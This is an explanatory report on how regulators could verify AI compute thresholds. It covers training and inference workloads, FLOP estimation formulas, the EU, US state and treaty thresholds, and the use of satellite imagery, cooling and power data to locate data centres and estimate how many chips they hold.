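# Detecting large AI training runs and shutting down data centres: the technology for verifying compute rules

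## Training runs, AI chips and what a regulator has to check

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that computer chips do, or their capacity to do it. Compute verification means checking claims about how much calculation an AI developer has done, on which machines and for what purpose. Governments are interested in these checks because some rules on advanced AI depend on how much compute is used. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. Some proposed international treaties would go further and cap or pause training compute.

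The developer currently supplies the figure that a regulator compares with such a threshold. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of confirming a reported figure or finding an unreported run. To do either, an inspector first has to know what a training run physically is.

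### How developers train a model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets the parameters. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides each training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token at each position. The loss is a number that measures how wrong those predictions were. In the backward pass, the chips work back from the loss to compute a gradient for every parameter, which indicates how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. A chip's memory holds only a little text at a time, so the chips usually repeat both passes on several small batches of text, called mini-batches, and add up the gradients. Finally, an optimisation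 algorithm adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

The tutorial illustrates this with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, trained on a single graphics card. The card could process 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at once, or 32,768 tokens, so a full batch of 524,288 tokens took 16 rounds of forward and backward passes before each update. At the measured speed of 105,000 tokens a second, an update took about five seconds.

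Models quickly become too large to train on a single chip. Avesani and colleagues roughly estimate that one chip would need more than three years to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, on a trillion tokens. Memory is an even tighter limit. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and training often needs four to ten times that much. Each Nvidia B200 chip in the cluster described in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) has 192 gigabytes.

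So developers spread the work over many chips. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. Before every update the chips exchange their gradients and combine them, so that all the copies make the same change and stay identical. The size of what each copy contributes is

$$S_{\text{grad}} = P \times s$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $s$ the number of bytes per value. For 100 billion parameters at two bytes, that is 200 gigabytes at every update. (How much of it crosses any particular cable depends on the exchange algorithm and the layout of the network.) When the model is too big for one chip, developers also split the model itself, either by giving successive layers to different chips or by dividing the calculations inside a layer.

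As a result, the chips in a large run have to work in lockstep. In Lablup's cluster of 504 chips, a single slow server could stall the whole job. Breakdowns are also routine. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 chips. Developers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which they can restart. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training the Swiss model Apertus on up to 4,096 chips. It attributes the main limit at large scale to communication between chips more than to their peak speed.

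A large training run has several features an inspector can look for. It needs fast links between chips, lasts for weeks and writes large files to storage at intervals. It may also show in the electricity supply. In the power model in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), training has a regular rhythm that inference lacks.

### Inference, and why the same chips can do both

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. The parameters stay fixed, so the chips have no gradients to exchange. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference into two phases. *Prefill* reads the user's whole input at once and, like training, is often limited by the chip's calculating speed. *Decode* then produces the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, and the chip spends much of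 its time fetching numbers from memory. When a user is waiting, inference also has to respond within seconds, and its network messages are often small, whereas training moves data in bulk.

These differences are a matter of degree. Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big arrays of numbers, and both need fast memory and, for large models, several linked chips. GPUs (graphics processors, now the most common AI chips) and Google's TPUs can do either. Google has since designed one TPU for training and another for inference, but Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both can run various workloads.

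Some AI chips, however, are designed specifically for running models. Groq's processors are one example, according to Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026*, and Nvidia now has the Groq 3 version in full production. Even so, Nvidia pairs racks of these processors with racks of ordinary GPUs. For most AI chips, then, counting the hardware shows a site's capacity but not whether it is used for training or inference. Inspectors should also expect to find a lot of inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of one part training compute to four parts inference.

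### Inside an AI data centre

A *server* holds a handful of AI chips, along with ordinary processors and memory. A *rack* is a cabinet that holds a stack of servers or their components, with shared power and cooling. One current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data*. A *cluster* is a set of chips linked closely enough to work on one job. Lablup's cluster had 63 servers with eight chips each.

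Networks connect racks into a cluster. Lablup's site had very fast links inside each server, a second network between servers for exchanging gradients, and separate networks for storage and for management. This separation matters for any scheme that places monitoring devices on cables, because gradients and checkpoints travel over different cables.

Electricity reaches a data centre through a grid connection, usually with the site's own transformers. An eight-chip server with Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 such chips need more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. By early 2025 leading developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, and at the same rate 100,000 chips would draw nearly 130 megawatts. Many sites also have backup batteries that take over at once and generators that start soon after. Where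 the backup covers the AI servers, cutting the grid connection does not by itself stop them.

Nearly all that electricity ends up as heat. Dense racks now often need liquid cooling, and the site needs large equipment to release the heat outdoors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings.

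### The case for compute, and its main weakness

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains why regulators would find compute easier to control than the data, algorithms or people behind an AI system.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because they take up big buildings and use a lot of power, and larger clusters are easier to detect. But a regulator can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company, but matched only 15% of the total to identified facilities. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more.

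Whoever holds a chip can also deny others access to its computing power by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. While one user occupies that capacity, nobody else can use it. Access to a published algorithm can't be denied in these ways because anyone can copy it, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Chips are discrete objects with measurable speeds, so a regulator can quantify both a cluster's capacity (in FLOP per second) and the compute used in a finished training run (in FLOP). Concentrated chip production makes this easier. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

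Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. The case for using it rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls predictably as its size, data and compute grow. But a lower loss is not a reliable guide to which tasks a model can manage, and better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. Developers can also improve results after the main run, for instance by using more compute for each answer, known as inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a measure that adds the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with its own weight, but describes it as imperfect.

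None of the laws compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches a duty to inference compute. The paper also lists known ways for a highly capable model to stay under a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. It seems right to conclude that a threshold is a useful first screen for choosing which models to examine more closely, and that someone still has to test what those models can do.

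### The prover and the verifier

Research on these checks borrows two terms from computer security. The *prover* has to show that it complied, and the *verifier* checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the verifier's job into four claims to confirm:

- the prover produced its declared models and outputs in the way it says;
- those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rule requires;
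- declared work accounts for all use of the known data centres;
- there are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for a violation.

A prover who meant to cheat would target the claim the verifier checks least well, so checking three claims well does not make up for neglecting the fourth. Even checking all four can only detect a violation. Penalising the prover or stopping the machines is a separate job, often for a separate body. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, checks nuclear sites but mainly refers apparent violations to states through the UN Security Council.

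The difficulty of verification depends mostly on who the verifier and the prover are. When the verifier is a national regulator and the prover is a company, the law can require the company to keep records and punish it for false ones. The regulator may also be willing to trust the chip maker, and it can get information from cloud companies that rent out chips.

Rival states have much less to rely on. Each may suspect that the other's chips, or the inspectors' equipment, contain a backdoor (a hidden means of access), and each has models and military secrets it wants to keep from inspectors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief calls for joint audits of hardware and software in this setting. A verifier could rerun a sample of the prover's declared work to see whether the results match, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that even this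 simple-sounding check requires a data centre that every party trusts not to leak what it handles.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record a short digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of the data centre. The party being checked would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. Experts disagree about whether hardware-based checks between states can work at all. Estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to a judgement that it can't be done.

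### Four levels of readiness

Policy papers often discuss a billing record and an unbuilt chip feature as though both were available. Four levels keep them apart.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed for governance | In routine use to enforce or check a rule on AI | Developers' own reports of training compute under the EU AI Act |
| Deployed for another purpose | In routine use for something else, and usable for governance | Cloud companies' billing records of chip-hours |
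| Prototype | Works in a test, but not in routine use | Software that infers from power draw and network traffic whether chips are training a model |
| Design | Exists on paper, with no complete working version | A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip that counts FLOP |

Ansari uses a different scale, which ranks mechanisms by technical maturity and puts functional prototypes in the same top tier as production systems. On that scale, software that recognises training counts as currently deployable in cooperative settings, because it was 95% accurate in tests across ten model architectures. But nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the training, which is the case a regulator would worry about most.

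The distinction between the two kinds of deployment matters most for shutdown. Many data centres have an emergency power-off button that cuts electricity to a room's equipment in a fire or electrical emergency. It works and is in routine use for safety. But the person who presses it normally works for the operator, and the operator can switch the power back on. To use the button as a kill switch, a regulator would need the legal authority to order a shutdown, someone on site to carry it out, and a way to confirm that the chips stay off.

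In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" broadly, to mean all the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt AI development on demand. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for such a halt, but the definition is useful whether or not one shares that goal.

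## Setting a compute threshold and calculating who could cross it

A regulator who sets a compute threshold has to choose a number of FLOP and then work out which developers have enough chips to reach it. One formula calculates training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training text, and another calculates it from the chips used and how long they ran.

### Calculating from the model

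A *dense* language model uses all of its parameters on every token. For such a model,

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens the model processes in training (a text that it processes twice counts twice). The 6 comes from the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the chips have to work out gradients for the parameters and also for the intermediate results that pass between layers. The formula leaves out some smaller items, such as the work of comparing tokens with one another.

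For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives $6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. Another two trillion tokens would push the total above the threshold.

Many recent models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, $N$ is the number of parameters that one token uses. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, close to the $3 \times 10^{24}$ cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute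 (MIRI). Using all 671 billion would give $6 \times 10^{25}$, which would wrongly put the model well above the EU threshold instead of below it.

### Calculating from the chips

The second formula is

$$C = n \times p \times u \times t$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $p$ the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, $u$ the utilisation (the share of that peak the job achieves) and $t$ the running time in seconds. Utilisation is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for memory, for one another and for repairs.

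An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it does $4 \times 10^{14}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in a day. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips or 290 days on 10,000. A developer with hundreds of thousands of chips could do such a run in about a month using only some of them.

Utilisation is usually the hardest of these terms for an outsider to know. At 30% the same run takes 3.9 million chip-days, and at 50% it takes 2.3 million. The number format matters too. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so if a rule counts operations without naming a format, the chip-days needed to reach its threshold are uncertain by about a factor of two.

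A regulator can use this formula without the developer's help if it knows roughly how many chips a site holds, which inspectors can sometimes estimate from the site's electricity supply. But the result is only the amount of training compute the chips could have supplied, since they may have spent the time on inference or on many small jobs. When a developer splits a run between sites, the total is harder to establish because it has to include every site that took part.

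The first formula describes the run itself, but usually only the developer knows the inputs. If the developer declares the chips and dates as well as the parameters and tokens, the regulator can compare the two estimates. If the chips and dates imply ten times as much compute as the parameters and tokens do, the developer has to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time. *Training compute thresholds*, a study by Erben and colleagues for the EU, covers both methods and warns that compute is hard to estimate for complex model designs and that the field needs standard procedures.

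### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold than the American laws and has detailed rules for counting compute. Under Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider can contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A lower threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission first proposed $10^{22}$ FLOP but raised it after a consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025). The Commission conceded that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

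The total is cumulative. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the first and usually the largest stage), fine-tuning, and the production of private *synthetic data* (training material generated by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If it builds a model by merging existing ones, the compute that went into those counts as well.

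Providers don't have to count compute used for evaluations or for work that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it. They can also leave out compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

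The Commission gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, but the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*).

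In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. It also covered clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second, if their chips had networking faster than 100 Gbit/s. A cluster at that threshold, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers, would reach $10^{26}$ operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation. The networking condition excluded chips that sat in the same building but couldn't easily work on one job. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that it still set a precedent by showing that governments can administer such reporting rules, although nobody tested the reports against a developer trying to mislead.

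State law now uses the same figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that the California legislature passed an earlier bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, which also uses the $10^{26}$ threshold, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

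| Rule | Training threshold | H100 chip-days at 40% utilisation | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP | 290,000 | In force, with fines available since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | $10^{26}$ operations | 2.9 million | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations | 2.9 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ operations | 2.9 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

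Under all four, the developer calculates its own compute. In the EU, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold and keep records of how it made its estimate, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It may estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives the permitted error as 30%, so a provider who reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in good faith may have passed $10^{25}$. Such an error matters little for a run far above the threshold, and it is a smaller problem than an unreported run.

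### MIRI's much lower limits

MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit large training runs outright, with the aim of preventing artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft has three limits on training:

- New training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP are banned.
- For models that existed before the treaty, further training above $10^{23}$ FLOP is banned.
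- Any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP needs approval in advance. The developer hands over its code, gives inspectors supervised access to its data and may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to agree in writing.

The treaty body could authorise exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

The draft also limits unmonitored hardware by requiring every cluster above 16 *H100-equivalents* to be in a declared facility. One H100-equivalent is the 16-bit speed of one H100 chip (990 trillion FLOP per second). Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have links between servers with a total capacity above 25 Gbit/s, or work together on a job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore exceed the limit. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would submit a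 register listing the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips in its clusters. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

The limit on hardware supports the limit on training by making an illegal run very slow. With 16-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, a cluster at the limit would need

$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} = 1.25 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds}$$

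to reach the cap, or about four years. MIRI's own figure is two years, because it assumes 8-bit numbers. Two years is the better figure for the draft as written, since its counting rule takes the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations, so that 8-bit operations count in full. On the same assumptions the cluster would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, where monitoring starts, in about a week.

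One reader objected in an online discussion that a 16-chip threshold is too low. He pointed out that the largest training runs take about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which would take a 16-chip cluster nearly 2,000 years. He argued that the treaty could allow more, since those runs haven't caused a catastrophe. Even if better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, 64 chips would still take about 50 years to produce a frontier model.

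The authors replied that he had used the wrong target. Their cap is $10^{24}$ FLOP, 500 times lower, and a 64-chip cluster using 8-bit numbers would reach it in six months. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the cap. The authors would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a developer can estimate training compute beforehand and can't know what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, so they choose a figure below the frontier and compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. They also expect a year or two to pass before any treaty takes effect, during which better algorithms would make a $10^{24}$ FLOP model more capable.

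Both sides have the arithmetic right but disagree about what the past shows. The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence about models trained with the algorithms of their day, but a hidden cluster could use later ones. The objector's tenfold allowance covers only about two years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, while MIRI wants a halt that could last decades. However, MIRI has no evidence that the danger begins anywhere near $10^{24}$ and calls its own figure a gamble.

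The low limits would also affect many developers and be hard to enforce. The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but not train successors at that scale. A run at the cap costs only about a million dollars, so the ban would reach far beyond the richest developers. MIRI considers clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easy to find and those below 100 potentially quite difficult, and it acknowledges that monitoring clusters as small as 16 chips is probably unreliable. The draft agreement mentions a staged alternative, in which countries would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. That would match the rules to what inspectors can check, but would also give a country more time to hide chips.

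### Algorithmic progress and the rising frontier

A fixed threshold loses its meaning as algorithms improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in the 2026 conference version of MIRI's draft, cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After $t$ years, a capability that once took $C_0$ would take

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^{t}}$$

At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold every 2.1 years. A capability that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP now would need about $10^{25}$ in two years and $10^{24}$ in a little over four. MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

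By the same calculation, a hardware limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to maintain the same level of assurance. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would also be wrong. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, which is probably its most controversial part. Without those restrictions, its compute limits would soon be out of date.

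European governments have instead complained that the threshold catches too many models. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so a model that needed exceptional resources in 2023 is now fairly ordinary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of $10^{26}$ with periodic reviews. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 it still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

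Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the rule is for. If the law is meant to cover only the few developers at the frontier, the threshold should rise as training budgets grow, but if it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, it should fall as algorithms improve. The EU's threshold already misses some strong models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about $5 \times 10^{24}$, both at or below half the threshold. They judge that both models, released in 2025, were near the frontier.

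### Distillation, reinforcement learning and inference

*Distillation* means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Generating text needs only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Suppose a dense teacher with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion parameters trains on them. The teacher's forward passes take $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the student's training only $6 \times 10^{22}$. Counting the forward passes, as the EU's rule on private synthetic data requires, raises the student's total more than thirtyfold, but that is still only about a fifth of the EU threshold. The teacher's own training may have taken $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a count that stops at the forward passes could leave out most of the compute on which the student's abilities depend.

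In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The formula with the factor of 6 gives too low a figure here, because it omits the compute used to generate the attempts. If a developer trains on one attempt in ten, and all are equally long, it uses about 26 FLOP per parameter for each token in the training set: 20 to generate the ten attempts and 6 to train on the one it keeps. The chip formula still works, but with a lower utilisation, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's peak speed unused.

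DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base model of DeepSeek-V3, largely with reinforcement learning. This produced a much stronger reasoner for perhaps a third more compute. MIRI's rounded totals for the two models differ by about $10^{24}$ FLOP, though the true difference could be much smaller. The EU and California both count such training toward their thresholds, but it adds little to a large total and may not push a model over the threshold. MIRI's separate limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP on further training of existing models addresses this more directly, since a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would be ten times that limit.

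Training thresholds of $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP don't count inference compute. A dense model uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token in inference and 6 in training, so its total inference compute overtakes its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training. Scher and colleagues see early signs of a shift towards inference in OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They think their treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but less so if capabilities come to depend more on inference. They add that once running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference too, with more intrusive checks. A limit on cluster size has the advantage of covering both training and inference.

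## Finding data centres and counting their chips

To check a training run from the chips and their running time, a regulator needs to know how many chips a developer has and where they are. Satellite images provide some of this information without the developer's help. Other methods need company records, a connection to the chips or entry to the building. More access generally gives a better count but is harder to obtain, especially between rival states.

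### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers find leads in news reports, company announcements and planning documents, then look for each site in satellite images. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse but frequent, and show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. To recognise equipment, the researchers buy much sharper images, ideally with each pixel covering 30 centimetres or less.

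From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch tells them apart by a combination of features:

- cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof;
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row beside the building;
- a substation, where equipment converts high-voltage electricity from the grid for use on the site.

This equipment shows what a site could run, but the chips may not have arrived yet. Epoch sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to work out when a site has started operating. A foreign verifier would need permission to fly drones there.

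Epoch estimates that by 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. (The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported was a share of chips, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.) Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, and Epoch warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. Epoch finds most sites because somebody announced them, reported on them or applied for a permit, so its coverage is weak evidence of how well the same methods would find a site a government was trying to hide.

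### From cooling to power, and from power to chips

Because a data centre has to get rid of so much heat, the size of its cooling equipment indicates how much power it can use. Epoch studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that it could predict a unit's capacity from visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{k \times m}{h}$$

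where $P_{\text{IT}}$ is the power available to the computing equipment (IT power), $k$ the capacity of one cooling unit, $m$ the number of units and $h$ an allowance for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch multiplies $P_{\text{IT}}$ by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most other operators.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Since the cooling capacity must lie between the IT power and the total power, the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 megawatts.

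The substation's transformers provide a separate estimate of a site's power. Their combined rated capacity is roughly the most the site can draw from the grid, although operators often install spares. Permits for backup generators usually list their number and size, but some of the largest AI sites have much less backup than they would need at full power. Epoch compares such estimates where it can. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

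To go from power to chips, a regulator divides by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment. Colossus, the cluster in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and needed about 300 megawatts:

$$\frac{300{,}000 \text{ kW}}{200{,}000 \text{ chips}} = 1.5 \text{ kW per chip}$$

A site with the same kind of chips and half the power would hold about 100,000.

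Epoch's own formula gives nearly the same ratio. An H100 accounts for an eighth of its server's 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts, and Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes 1.45 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads raises the site's total to about 2 kilowatts per chip. A regulator who mistook a site's total power of 300 megawatts for its IT power would count roughly 200,000 H100s where there were fewer than 150,000.

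The ratio also changes with each generation of chips. An Nvidia H100 can draw 0.7 kilowatts, while each B200 in a 72-chip rack can draw 1.2, or 2.1 with Epoch's allowance for the rest of the equipment. But the B200 is also about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 with 8-bit numbers, the measure Epoch uses to compare chips (MIRI's draft treaty uses 16-bit speed).

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 300 MW of IT power | Capacity in H100-equivalents, at 8 bits |
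|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.45 kW | 206,000 | 206,000 |
| B200 | 2.1 kW | 144,000 | 360,000 |

A regulator who applied the Colossus ratio to a site full of B200s would count too many chips and still underestimate the site's capacity by almost half. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows the same trend at one site. It projects that IT power there will rise by two-thirds between September 2026 and the third quarter of 2028, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while computing capacity will grow four and a half times. When Epoch can't find out which chips a site has, it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

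Epoch puts the error at a factor of 1.4 or less in 80% of its estimates of IT power. For an estimate of 300 megawatts, the range is 214 to 420 megawatts, or about 143,000 to 280,000 chips at the Colossus ratio. Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, but Epoch hasn't seen errors that large. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exact. Where it had some other figure to compare with, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This isn't an independent test, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same data.

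An error of this size is acceptable if the aim is only to choose which sites to examine. At 40% utilisation, 143,000 H100s could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 20 days and 280,000 could do it in about 10, so the regulator would want to examine the site either way. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

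Researchers and investors already use satellite imagery to follow data centre construction, though not to verify compute rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the consultancy SemiAnalysis sells a similar model, and that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. A government inspectorate would have to train its own analysts.

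### Grid connections and electricity use

A national regulator can also ask electricity companies for their records. A large data centre has to apply for its grid connection, often years before it opens, and the application gives an upper limit on the site's power. The supplier then meters how much the site uses. A site with a 300-megawatt connection that uses 30 megawatts probably isn't running most of its chips. Detailed meter readings may also help to show what kind of job the chips are doing.

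These records are routinely used for planning and billing, but they don't show which sites run AI, since aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of electricity. Some AI sites generate their own power with gas turbines, so the supplier's records can understate how much electricity they use. In the United States these turbines need an air-quality permit, and Epoch can often see them in satellite images.

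The method works less well for small clusters. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 H100s need 15 megawatts, which stands out in most places. A hundred chips need 150 kilowatts, less than many large supermarkets use. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft allows outside declared facilities need only 24 kilowatts. This helps explain MIRI's doubts about finding small clusters.

### Tracking chips before buildings

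*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by two MIRI researchers, recommends tracking mainly chips and their supply chain rather than hoping to detect secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading training over several sites, so many modest buildings could do the work of one large one, but the supply chain passes through very few companies. MIRI's *Summary* of the work adds that many data centres don't train AI, so a search for buildings would turn up many irrelevant ones.

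One advantage of monitoring buildings is that they stay in place, while a single truck can move a rack of chips out of a declared site overnight. The MIRI researchers therefore want inspectors to monitor both buildings and chips, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

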